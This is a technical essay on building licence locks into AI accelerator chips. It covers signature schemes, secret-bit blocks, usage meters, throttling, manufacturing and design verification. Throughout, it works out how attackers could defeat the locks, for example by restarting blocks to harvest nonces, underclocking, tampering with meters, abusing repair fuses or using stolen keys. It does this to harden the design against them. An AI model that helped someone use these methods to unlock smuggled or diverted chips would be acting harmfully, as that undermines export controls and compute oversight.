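Hash-based signatures depend on much less. A hash function turns any message into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find a message that produces a given fingerprint. Very roughly, the signer starts with secret numbers and publishes a fingerprint that summarises them all. To sign a message, the signer reveals values derived from some of those numbers, chosen according to the message. The chip hashes the revealed values repeatedly and checks that the result matches the published fingerprint, so a forger would have to run the hash function backwards.

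NIST has standardised one such scheme as SLH-DSA. It is the final version of Sphincs+, which the OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks already supports. An SLH-DSA public key is only 32 to 64 bytes, but the signatures are very large:

| Signature | Bytes per signature | Data returned to a 10,000-block chip | Rough size of the checking circuit | Confidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | 64 | 0.6 MB | 12,000 to 20,000 gates | Poor: quantum computers would break it, and AI may have weakened it already |
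| ML-DSA, highest level | 4,627 | 46 MB | 40,000 gates or more | Good, but its lattice structure is under active attack |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures | 7,856 | 79 MB | 12,000 to 20,000 gates | Best: it needs only a sound hash function |
| SLH-DSA, highest level, compact version | 29,792 | 298 MB | Similar | Best, with a larger margin |

The circuit sizes are estimates, and nobody is publicly known to have built any of these as a security block. ML-DSA's size comes mostly from memory, because it works with lists of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long. At six transistors per bit, storing one list takes about 35,000 transistors, almost Petrie's entire budget for a block, and the calculation needs more than one list. An SLH-DSA block is mostly a single hash circuit, used about two thousand times per check. The block can process the signature piece by piece as it arrives, so it doesn't need to store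 the whole signature.

An accelerator that moves terabytes every second can easily handle 79 megabytes of signatures a day, but the volume is more of a nuisance for an isolated data centre. After a full restart, 10,000 chips would need 786 gigabytes of signatures. The issuer would have to calculate 100 million signatures, which is slow with SLH-DSA.

A standard technique solves most of this. The issuer hashes a chip's 10,000 licences in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, then signs only that fingerprint. Each block receives the shared signature plus 14 hashes of 32 bytes, enough to show that its licence was part of the calculation. The chip then needs about 4.5 megabytes instead of 79, and the issuer calculates one signature per chip. Every block still checks the signature for itself, so the method doesn't create a central check that an attacker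 could force.

SLH-DSA should therefore probably replace ECDSA as the main design. Petrie already calls for some blocks to use quantum-resistant algorithms, and the events of 2026 are a reason to make that the default. Fewer blocks could use ML-DSA. If most routes through the chip pass through both types of block, a flaw in ML-DSA alone won't unlock those routes, and the chip gets much of the benefit of a combined scheme without fitting both circuits into every block.

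The chip should require both signatures, because a block that accepted either ECDSA or SLH-DSA alone would be only as strong as ECDSA. Hurst points out the equivalent mistake in software, where a computer that trusts a new signing key but still trusts the old, broken one remains exposed.

### Blocks with secret keys

Each of Petrie's secret-key blocks stores its own 256-bit key in antifuses, and the issuer has a copy. The block outputs a random nonce, which the issuer encrypts with AES-256. The block does the same calculation and accepts the licence if the results match. The encrypted message should include the allowance, so that the owner can't change it.

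AES still looks secure in 2026. Anthropic reports an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it works on a weakened version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. AES-256 has 14 rounds. The attack also needs about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the same key, while a block that uses one licence a day for five years produces fewer than 2,000 encrypted messages. Quantum computers also threaten AES much less than they threaten elliptic-curve cryptography.

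Petrie's area figure for this block is far too small, but a corrected one still looks acceptable. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an AES-128 circuit with 2,400 gates. Protecting AES against attackers who measure the chip's power use raises this to about 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these protected circuits would use 0.3% of an H100's transistors. AES-256 would need somewhat more, but would probably still fit within 40,000 transistors.

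If each of a million chips had 1,000 blocks of this type, the issuer's list of keys would take up 32 gigabytes. Protecting that list is part of the wider problem of guarding the issuer's signing keys.

### Blocks with no cryptography

In the last type, each block stores 10,000 random secret bits in antifuses, and the issuer has a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the 50 bits stored there. The owner sees those bits when the licence arrives, so every licence reveals part of the secret. To slow this leak, Petrie would make the licences monthly, and allows for about 100 over five years.

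A hundred licences reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. Petrie reasons that an attacker would then know 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. That would take about 34 million (2^25) attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second.

This overestimates the security, because not every request contains exactly 25 unknown bits. Some contain only 15, and those are a thousand times easier to guess. For any one position, the attacker has a 50% chance of knowing the bit and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is 75%. For all 50 positions it is

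0.75^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one attempt per second, that takes about 20 days on average. A designer who wanted a year of protection would have to look again at the sizes:

| Licences used | Average time to guess, 10,000-bit secret | Average time to guess, 20,000-bit secret |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 years | 33,000 years |
| 100 | 20 days | 500 years |
| 150 | 13 minutes | 4 years |
| 200 | No guessing needed | 20 days |

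The table assumes the worst case, in which no licence repeats a bit that an earlier one revealed. If requests were purely random, some bits would repeat, so a hundred licences would reveal about 3,900 bits and guessing would take about two years. But an attacker can restart the block until it asks for mostly new bits and send only those requests to the issuer, so it is safer to plan for the worst case.

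The number of licences matters most, and the number needed depends on how often the owner restarts the chip. If a chip has 100 licences and uses one a month for five years, 40 are left for restarts, or about one every six or seven weeks. A data centre that cut the power once a week would use up all 100 in less than two years. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would allow many more restarts, which is well worth the extra antifuses.

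The estimates also depend on the block drawing a new nonce after each wrong guess. If it kept the old one, an attacker who knew half the secret could restart the block about 2,100 times until only 13 of the requested bits were unknown, and then try all 8,192 combinations. The whole attack would take less than three hours. The one-second delay also has to hold even if the attacker speeds up the chip's clock, and the attacker must not be able to read the antifuses directly or force the block to repeat an old nonce.

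Each block has a different secret, so a correct guess unlocks only one block. An attacker can work on all the blocks at once, but some will take much longer than average. If a chip had 1,000 blocks and each took 20 days on average, unlocking them all would take about five months. The attacker would gain one month of use, provided the circuit fixes the allowance at one month. The secret bits don't protect the allowance the way a signature does, so if the blocks read the allowance from the licence, the attacker could choose any amount.

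If the block can burn antifuses while in use, the issuer and the block could use a much stronger arrangement, dividing the secret into 100 separate groups of 50 bits and using each group once, with a 100-bit counter to record which comes next. An attacker would then learn nothing about the next licence from old ones and would have to guess all 50 bits, with about a 1 in 10^15 chance of success per attempt. The block would also need only 5,100 antifuses instead of 10,000. Petrie's version avoids burning antifuses after the chip leaves a trusted factory, so an attacker can't interfere by cutting off the high voltage. If the block reads each counter bit back before accepting a licence, the one-time groups look like the better choice.

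## Measuring use and limiting an unlicensed chip

A licence permits a stated amount of work, so the chip has to measure its work and limit itself when the licence runs out. Both mechanisms affect honest owners as well as attackers. A poor meter counts work the chip never did against the owner's licence, and an abrupt stop can ruin a training run.

### What a chip could count

Kulp and colleagues at RAND listed the quantities a chip could meter, and O'Gara and colleagues adapted part of the list to show what kind of work each quantity reveals.

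Elapsed time is the easiest measure of use to explain, since a week's licence lasts a week whatever the chip does. But it doesn't track the chip's work, so an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one. The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't slow down.

Counting clock cycles is close to measuring time. The counter advances with the chip's own clock, so an owner who slows that clock to stretch the licence also slows the chip. The count doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or waiting for data.

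Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring what regulators try to limit. Ansari explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But the RAND list separates floating-point circuits, for high-accuracy matrix multiplication, from integer circuits, for high-speed multiplication. A meter on only one kind of circuit would miss a model that the owner had converted to use the other. Metering both could still give a misleading count, because a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one would each count as one operation.

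Memory traffic includes the model's parameters, its intermediate results and its training data. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read all 70 gigabytes. With a single read, it can generate a token for one user or for each of a hundred users, so the memory traffic is the same in both cases apart from each user's own data.

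Traffic between chips shows that an owner is training or running a model across several GPUs. PCIe traffic can also show that the owner is loading data or saving the model. A model that fits on one GPU produces little of either kind of traffic, and better training methods reduce it further. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

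Energy use shows how hard the hardware is working, but power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other demanding work, such as a climate simulation. The sensors are also often on the circuit board, where the owner can reach them. Some owners of gaming cards already solder an extra resistor across the current sensor, so that it reads too low and the card draws more power than its limit.

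Combining several measurements shows more clearly what a chip is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and memory readings, but only with cooperative cloud customers. No one has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. A licence that covers all work avoids this problem because no one has to classify what the chip is computing.

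### Petrie's case for clock cycles

This is largely why Petrie chose to measure use in clock cycles for the 2024 firmware design, which only has to turn chips on or off. All AI chips can count cycles, and the rule is simple because a cycle allowance is close to a time allowance. AI chips probably also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

This seems the right choice for a basic licence. Owners would pay for idle cycles, but data-centre GPUs are too expensive to leave idle for long.

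The cycle count can still understate the work. A GPU generating answers spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its owner might halve the speed of the computing clock and lose only a fifth of the output. The licence would then last twice as long and yield 60% more work. One remedy is to convert each clock's count into time at that clock's normal speed and deduct the largest result from the licence. Slowing one clock would then gain the owner nothing, and slowing all of them would slow the chip by the same factor as it extended the licence.

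An attacker could also tamper with the wires that carry the count. Petrie accepts that this is hard to prevent, and follows the RAND report in suggesting using several meters and checking that their readings agree. For example, an H100 can do a little over a million arithmetic operations per clock cycle. If the operation meter had advanced by 10^18 since the last check and the cycle meter by 10^11, the chip would have done ten million operations per cycle. That is impossible, so at least one meter must be wrong.

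This check works best on a busy chip. If the chip were working at 40% of its peak, the attacker could hide up to 60% of the cycles before the readings implied a speed above that peak. Adding energy or memory traffic to the comparison would reduce how much the attacker could hide, though the attacker might tamper with those meters too.

A failed check needs a penalty, or the attacker can try again. Petrie suggests that the chip throw away the rest of its allowance, but a false alarm would then penalise an honest owner. If 10,000 chips ran the check every hour, they would run it about 88 million times a year, and with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, honest owners would lose about 88 licences a year. Requiring two failures in a row would remove most random errors and give an attacker at most one more hour. It would not help an owner whose sensor had broken, so the issuer would also need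 a way to replace allowances lost to faults.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the performance counters on today's chips. A licence meter should allow a reset only under specified conditions, such as a renewal. In Petrie's 2025 design, each security block keeps its own allowance. Petrie also suggests duplicating the counters within a block so that one circuit edit isn't enough to defeat it.

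### How long a licence should last

At 1.7 gigahertz, close to an H100's top speed, Petrie's example licence lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

A shorter licence stops a diverted chip sooner but needs more renewals. The last column below shows how much computing an owner of 10,000 H100s could do with one full licence per chip after the issuer had stopped renewing them:

| Licence length | Clock cycles | Renewals per chip in five years | Most operations by 10,000 H100s |
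|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.1 × 10^12 | 43,800 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1,826 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 6.8 days | 10^15 | 268 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 61 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10^16 | 20 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

These are upper limits because they assume that every chip does 8-bit arithmetic at its peak speed. If real training ran at 40% of that speed, the 10,000 chips could do about 5 × 10^24 operations under the example licence, half the EU threshold. Under a 90-day licence, they could do about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. So a licence of about a week is reasonable for clusters of this size, while a three-month licence would let an owner who had broken the rules finish a substantial training run.

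The length matters most if the chips stay switched on where they are, for example because their owner has secretly handed them to a banned customer. Any licences stored on the chip add to the time in the table.

A cloud company with an internet connection can use software to renew licences daily with little effort. An isolated data centre needs somebody to carry files in and out, so weekly licences would save a lot of work. The issuer can give them licences of different lengths. It could also start a new customer on short licences and lengthen them after a successful inspection.

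### Refusing to start, halting or slowing down

Designers could prevent the chip from starting without a licence, much as secure boot already prevents a chip from starting with unsigned firmware. A start-up check isn't enough by itself, because data centres can keep GPUs running for months without a restart, so a chip could run for months after its licence expired.

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip halts as soon as its allowance reaches zero, so it has to compare its meter with its allowance often. Petrie worries that an attacker might find a way to use the chip without triggering this comparison, and suggests tying the comparison to frequent operations that are hard to disable. Halting is the strongest limit, but also the harshest on an honest owner whose renewal is late, because they can't test the chip or retrieve what is in its memory.

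The RAND proposal cuts an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its computational performance. This is gentler than halting the chip and nearly as effective at preventing the training of a leading model. A fallback to one-eighth speed would be much weaker, since 80,000 unlicensed chips could then match 10,000 licensed ones.

However, the designer has to decide what the 1% applies to. Suppose the chip limits only its arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so an unlicensed one could still do 2 × 10^13. Now suppose its owner runs the 70-billion-parameter model for a single user. Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total. The memory supplies about 3 terabytes a second, enough to read the parameters 43 times, so the chip needs

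43 × 1.4 × 10^11 ≈ 6 × 10^12 operations per second

That is 0.3% of the chip's peak, so the 1% limit wouldn't slow it. Each unlicensed chip could serve about three users at full speed, so 10,000 of them could serve about 30,000 users, or run 30,000 AI agents. The chips would be useless for training a leading model but still well worth smuggling.

Limiting memory traffic to 1% as well would reduce the same chip to less than one token every two seconds for a single user. A design team should therefore set the fallback by testing the whole chip on several kinds of AI work, including the slowest and least efficient ones.

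O'Gara and colleagues note that throttling could also limit one capability and leave the others intact. Cutting only the traffic between GPUs could suit an agreement that restricts large training runs, but it is too lenient for stolen chips, which could still run smaller models.

### Graded limits on a simulated A100

The July 2026 simulation of an A100 by Ma, Forzani and colleagues is useful evidence that engineers could build graded limits cheaply. They designed four limiters for the GPU's on-chip memory, mostly by adapting mechanisms that modern processors already use. "Shared memory" in the table is a small, fast memory inside each computing unit. The losses of speed are for one-eighth of the normal resource or, for the cache delay, eight times the normal delay:

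| What the limiter restricts | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating an answer | Added flip-flops | Clock cycles to take full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache capacity | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not clear from the simulation |
| Rate of cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

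A flip-flop stores one bit, so all of these additions are tiny. The limiters also act quickly. Even 80,000 cycles take only about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

This was not a test of licensing. The simulation did not include a licence, an allowance or an attacker trying to restore full speed.

The results suggest that no single limiter of this kind would sufficiently restrict a chip whose licence has expired. The cache delay mainly slows small batches of work, while the other three limiters mainly slow large ones, and the effect shifts at batch sizes of roughly 500 to 1,000. If a chip had only one kind of limit, its owner could avoid much of the slowdown by changing the batch size.

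Even the strongest of the four limits leaves the chip running at a fifth of its normal speed. When Ma and colleagues combined limits in pairs, most pairs slowed the chip by less than multiplying their separate effects would predict, because both limits held up the same work. If the limits acted independently, two that each left a fifth of normal speed would together leave 4%, and a third such limit would reduce this to 0.8%.

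Slowing the clocks is probably a better way to reach 1%. Ma and colleagues left clock speed out of their designs because lowering it slows everything on the chip, including work unrelated to AI, but that is an advantage when a licence has expired. A circuit that let through one clock pulse in every hundred would slow all the logic it controlled to 1%, whatever the batch size. The team would have to apply it to the memory system as well as the computing units.

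### Intel On Demand

Intel's On Demand programme covered two generations of Xeon server processors that combined a licence check, a meter and a lock. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could pay once to unlock a feature permanently, or pay according to use. The features included circuits that speed up data transfer, database analysis and encryption.

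According to the Linux kernel documentation, a customer unlocks a feature by loading a signed activation file onto the processor, which checks it using a key certificate installed earlier. If the check succeeds, the processor changes its configuration, and the feature becomes fully active after a complete restart.

Intel's documentation (2022) describes a simple meter, a counter that only goes up and records how long the processor has been on, normally in seconds. Further counters cover individual features. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the meter's record so that others can check that the record is genuine. An accelerator's licence meter could work in much the same way.

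The lock was much milder than anything in Petrie's designs or the RAND proposal. A Xeon without an On Demand licence lacked only the extra features and still worked as an ordinary processor, so the lock would not have made a stolen chip worthless.

Intel appears to have abandoned its pay-to-unlock system for CPU features. TechSpot reports that the company archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. Tom's Hardware adds that most of the project's documents have disappeared from Intel's website, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't support pay-to-unlock.

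Customers objected to paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Their reaction suggests that a chipmaker won't add a stricter lock to please its customers. The chipmaker would need another reason to add one, either a legal requirement or access to a market that export controls would otherwise close.

### Letting a licence expire without ruining a job

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one that stops can hold up all the others. If each of 10,000 chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing its weekly renewal, at least one would stop in about 63% of weeks.

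Overlapping the licences greatly reduces this risk. With 6.8-day licences, the owner could request the next one when half the allowance was left. If a lost file or a software error made the renewal fail, the owner would still have more than three days to try again. But a chip could then hold up to one and a half licences at a time, so a diverted cluster might run for about ten days instead of seven. The issuer can allow for this when choosing the licence length.

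The chip should also warn its owner, perhaps a day and then an hour before the allowance runs out. The owner's scheduling software could respond by saving the current job and not starting new ones. The software needs to read the remaining allowance but must not be able to change it. On a chip with security blocks, the warning has to be based on the block with the least allowance left, since that one will stop first.

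Saving a job doesn't take long. If a model in training has a trillion parameters and needs 12 bytes for each, including the extra values that training uses, a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second could save all 12 terabytes in two minutes. Large training runs already save their progress regularly because hardware fails, so even a sudden stop should erase only the work done since the last save.

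A cautious designer might reserve the last ten minutes of each allowance for saving work. These minutes have to count against the licence, because if the chip gave ten free minutes at every start, its owner could keep restarting it and never need a licence.

Saving work is much simpler before the licence expires than after the allowance has reached zero. A GPU running at 1% speed could still copy 80 gigabytes out of its memory over PCIe in about a minute. A halted chip might not be able to copy anything, especially if its security blocks control the switches that route data. The designer could leave one path open for copying, but Petrie wants several security blocks on every data path, and auditors would have to ensure that no one could use the open path for computing.

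Warnings don't help in a power cut. The saved work survives on the storage system, but if each licence must match a fresh nonce, the job can't resume until new licences arrive. For planned maintenance, the owner can wait until the current licence has nearly run out and have somebody ready to renew it.

Alternatively, the chip could record how much of its licence it has used. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that keeps its value in fast memory, copies it to permanent memory every hour, and uses a capacitor to power one last copy if the power fails. An attacker who disabled the capacitor could cut the power just before each hourly copy and get almost an hour of uncounted use each time. To prevent this, the chip could deduct a full hour from the licence whenever it starts, so an honest owner would lose at most an hour per restart.

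If a chip saved its remaining allowance in permanent memory, that memory would need protection against an owner restoring an old copy. A stolen chip would also keep its allowance while it was being moved. For chips at serious risk of smuggling, it is better to lose the allowance at power-off, even though this makes power cuts more disruptive. Saving the allowance makes more sense in an isolated data centre that inspectors visit, where a renewal may take days and a missing chip is easier to notice.

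## Fabricating the chip and checking what the foundry made

Nvidia designs accelerators but has a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Other companies test, package and ship the chips. Any of these companies could weaken the licence check, by accident or on purpose, so the designers have to plan for manufacturing and inspection while they can still change the design.

### From circuit description to delivered chip

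Engineers write a circuit description, which is code that specifies what each part of the chip does on every clock cycle. Design software turns this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. A mask maker turns the layout into masks, which the foundry uses to print chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. After a first round of tests on the wafer, a packaging company cuts out the working chips and mounts each one with its memory.

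| Step | Who handles it | What licensing adds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | Chip designer and suppliers of ready-made circuits | The security blocks or security module | A mistake or hidden bypass ends up in every chip |
| Layout | Chip designer | Positions for the blocks within the essential logic | Design software removes protective circuits |
| Masks | Mask maker or foundry | The issuer's public key | The masks contain a wrong or additional key |
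| Fabrication | Foundry | Only the extra circuits | The foundry alters some chips or makes more than it reports |
| Wafer test | Foundry or test company | An identity for each chip, and tests of the lock | Thieves take chips that still have test access |
| Packaging and final test | Packaging company | Any secret keys, and the closing of test access | Someone copies the secrets or leaves test access open |
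| Delivery | Distributors and server makers | A list of chip identities for the issuer | Chips go to an unapproved buyer |

The layout step can remove protections that were in the design. Design software removes redundant circuits, so it may merge Petrie's duplicate allowance counters, which always hold the same number. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that optimisation can simplify or collapse other protective circuits in the same way. Engineers have to mark the duplicates as protected, then check the finished layout as well as the code.

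Machines that test wafers use scan chains, which connect a chip's storage bits so that the machine can read and write them directly. On a chip with security blocks, the machine could write any number into an allowance counter. The designers should either leave these counters out of the scan chains or make the chip clear them whenever it enters or leaves test mode. Caliptra already does something similar with its secrets, according to a presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2023), the industry group that develops it.

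The testers also have to run the chip at full speed, which requires a licence. A mode that ignored the licence check would be convenient, but it would make untested chips very attractive to thieves. It would be safer for the issuer to keep a guarded signing machine at the test site and grant licences that last a few minutes.

Ordinary tests show whether a chip works. For these chips, testers also have to confirm that each block stops working without a licence and rejects any licence with a bad signature or an old nonce. Otherwise, they could pass a chip whose blocks were permanently unlocked.

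### Mask ROM, fuses and physical unclonable functions

Petrie puts the issuer's public key in mask ROM because a factory worker could burn the wrong key into antifuses, by mistake or deliberately. Mask ROM also protects against the theft of blank chips, because a thief could burn their own key into blank antifuses and then sign licences for the chips. With the key in the masks and an allowance that starts at zero, a chip is locked from the moment the foundry finishes it.

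The disadvantage is that nobody can ever replace the key, even if someone steals the matching private key.

Firmware-signing keys have the same problem, and chipmakers deal with it by providing several keys. The baseline design in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has 16 fuse slots for fingerprints of the chipmaker's public keys, and other fuses that can cancel keys after the chip is in use. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* says that Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, stores one fingerprint covering 16 keys, the first 15 of which can be cancelled. OpenTitan keeps a set of public keys in the chip's ROM, so a team could combine permanent keys with fuses that cancel them.

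Cancelling a key is less useful for licensing than for firmware. A smuggler who has a stolen issuer key won't burn the fuse that cancels it. The issuer can require lawful owners to burn the fuse before they get another licence, so that the stolen key won't work on those chips if they are diverted later. This doesn't help with chips that are already missing, so the issuer still has to prevent the key from being stolen.

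A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a third way to store data. It generates a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. In one common type, the chip reads which of its memory cells settle at 0 and which at 1 when it powers on. Nobody chooses this pattern, and it is different on every chip.

| | Mask ROM | Fuse memory | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's public key | Best choice, but permanent | Possible, but someone could burn in the wrong key | Impossible, because nobody can choose the number |
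| Chip's identity | Impossible, because all chips from the same masks match | Best choice | Possible, but the chip has to correct small errors in each reading |
| Secret keys | Unsuitable, because every chip would have the same one | Possible, but a laboratory might read the fuses | Possible, and harder to read while the power is off |

The PUF has only a limited advantage in protecting secrets. Petrie and Aarne point out that the chip has to regenerate the secret to use it, and an attacker might then read it from the wires and registers it passes through. O'Gara and colleagues add that PUFs based on memory cells don't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. Petrie's main block keeps no secrets, so it needs only mask ROM for the key and fuses for the identity.

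### What a separate key for each batch would cost

Petrie's idea of using a different issuer key for each batch would also limit the damage from a stolen key. With the key in mask ROM, each new key needs at least one new mask, and only one if the designers encode the key in a single layer of wiring.

Suppose that mask costs $500,000 and the foundry makes a million chips:

| Chips per key | Keys | Extra masks | Total extra cost | Extra cost per chip |
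|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9 | $4.5 million | $4.50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | $49.5 million | $49.50 |

Even $49.50 is very little for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The extra work may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. With 10,000 chips per key, the foundry would have to change the mask about every 170 wafers if every chip worked, and somebody would have to check each new mask. The issuer would also have to guard 100 private keys. If it kept them all in one vault, a single burglary could still expose every batch.

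A cheaper option would be to put 16 public keys in every block's mask ROM and use fuses to select one. Six fuses are enough if a valid selection has exactly three burned, since there are 20 ways to choose three fuses from six. An attacker can't switch to another key by burning more fuses, because a fourth burned fuse makes the selection invalid. The smallest SLH-DSA public keys are 32 bytes each, so 16 of them take up 4,096 bits. That requires roughly 4,000 transistors, a tenth of Petrie's budget for a block.

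A factory worker could still select the wrong key, but only from the issuer's own 16. The fuse method is somewhat less safe than separate masks, because a thief with one stolen private key and a supply of blank chips could burn the fuses to select that key. It therefore depends on good control of chips before they are programmed.

### Loading identities and secrets

Nvidia already has some involvement in provisioning, as a founding partner of Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance describes this sequence:

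1. A new chip has blank fuses and almost all its functions closed. The test machine unlocks it and runs the first wafer tests.
2. The machine burns in tokens, which work like passwords for moving the chip to its next stage.
3. After further tests, the machine moves the chip to a manufacturing stage, burns in fingerprints of the firmware-signing keys and has the chip set up a secret seed.
4. The chip uses the seed to create its identity and requests a certificate for it. A protected signing computer on an isolated network checks the request and signs the certificate.
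5. The machine moves the chip to its production stage, which closes the test access.

Each change of stage burns fuses, so the chip can't return to an earlier stage. Licensing would add the block identities in step 3 and a report to the issuer in step 4.

The chip may travel between companies partway through this sequence. In OpenTitan's manufacturing plan, the identity and unlock tokens are already on the chip when the wafer leaves for the packaging plant. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the manufacturer can also put chips into a locked test stage for the journey, so a thief would need a token to use the test functions.

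For Petrie's main blocks, the factory never handles anything that would help someone forge a licence. The secret-key blocks are riskier because the issuer needs a copy of every key. OpenTitan's plan sends the unlock tokens to each chip unencrypted. If a factory loaded licence secrets that way, anyone who recorded the test machine's traffic could later sign licences for those blocks.

It would be safer for each block to generate its own secret. The chip would encrypt the secrets with the issuer's public key and send them out once. After the issuer confirms that it has recorded them, the test machine should burn a fuse to close that output permanently. It should wait for this confirmation because nobody could license a block whose secret was lost. The equipment also has to cope with network failures, which OpenTitan's plan handles by storing messages until the connection returns.

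Loading secrets also takes time on expensive test machines. Suppose burning one antifuse takes 10 microseconds and about half the bits in a random secret need burning. Loading a thousand secret-key blocks with 256 bits each would then take about 1.3 seconds per chip. Loading a thousand of the blocks without cryptography, with 10,000 bits each, would take 50 seconds, which is another reason to use that type sparingly.

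After final testing, the issuer should receive a list of every finished chip's identity and refuse to license any chip not on it. Ansari describes a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) includes a project to trace chips from design to application, which may provide some of the groundwork.

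### Faulty blocks and repairs

Some blocks won't work because of dust or other defects. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, the share of chips with at least one faulty block is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The share of chips with a faulty block depends heavily on the fault rate. It would be about 9.5% at a rate of one in 100,000 and 63% at one in 10,000.

A reasonable guess is that one block in a million would be faulty. Ten thousand blocks would cover about 4 square millimetres of an H100. If the foundry's process leaves one serious defect in every 10 square centimetres, about 0.4% of chips would have a defect inside a block, which works out to one faulty block in 2.5 million. The same process would leave at least one defect on 56% of chips, so the blocks would add very little to the number of chips lost to defects.

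The H100's die has 144 main computing units, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on, so a chip with a few faulty units can still be sold. If a faulty security block is inside a computing unit, the manufacturer can switch off that unit. A block that controls a shared route is harder to do without, so the designers would need to provide a spare route with its own security block.

A repair fuse for a faulty block should switch off the block together with the logic it controls, so that a thief who burned every repair fuse would have a chip that does nothing. Designers must not use the simplest repair, a fuse that only makes the chip ignore the faulty block, because a thief could burn that fuse for all 10,000 blocks and remove the licence check.

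Owners also return chips that fail in use, and engineers need test access to find out why. OpenTitan has a repair stage for this. Entering it requires a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases the owner's stored data. The chip's internal keys also change, so the engineers can't recover secrets that the old keys protected. Once a chip enters repair, it can never return to normal use. OpenTitan also has a version of the production stage that permanently blocks a chip from entering repair.

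For licensed accelerators, the repair stage should leave the security blocks working, so that a returned chip still needs a licence. The manufacturer could use the version without a repair stage for chips at high risk of smuggling. It would learn less about why those chips fail, but thieves would have no repair tokens to steal.

### Checking the design before fabrication

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. For example, a Trojan could add a billion cycles to every allowance when the chip receives a secret 128-bit number, which no ordinary test would try.

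Someone on the design team could do more damage than the foundry. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate the threat at 10 out of 10 if designers, integrators and manufacturers all conspire, 8 if the manufacturer is not involved, and 6 if the designer is not involved. These scores only rank the scenarios, but the reasoning is convincing. A designer knows which inputs are rare enough to hide a trigger, while a foundry has to add circuits to a finished layout, where they are easier to find.

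This makes the small size of Petrie's blocks especially valuable, because several teams can read the full description of a 9,000-gate circuit, which is impossible with an 80-billion-transistor chip. Outside reviews of open designs are already normal. For example, the security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, partly to assess its defences against deliberately induced faults.

Formal verification can go further than reading, because software checks the design against every possible sequence of inputs. For a security block, the most important rules to prove would be:

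- The allowance is zero after power-on.
- The allowance rises only after the block has checked a valid licence for its current nonce.
- The essential logic does nothing while the allowance is zero.

O'Gara and colleagues think that exhaustive proof for every component under all relevant conditions is probably infeasible, but that it is worth pursuing such proof for the most critical components. A security block is a good candidate. Proving that every useful path through the whole accelerator passes through a block would be much harder.

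The team can also test the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. An FPGA prototype could process millions of genuine and forged licences before anyone pays for masks. It wouldn't show whether the random number generator is unpredictable, whether the antifuses burn reliably, or whether the blocks slow down a real accelerator, because these depend on the final silicon.

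Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping an FPGA in the finished product to run some or all of a guarantee processor's logic. The FPGA's regular structure should be easier to inspect, and the owner of the design could load different but equivalent circuits, so a foundry wouldn't know where to put a Trojan. This approach suits a separate processor better than thousands of tiny blocks. The FPGA's configuration would also need protection, since an attacker who could change it could delete the licence check.

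AI models can now do part of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* includes a trial on NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia published. An automated AI workflow examined the module that receives configuration commands, identified what needed protection and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to send them. The other command went to an unused address.

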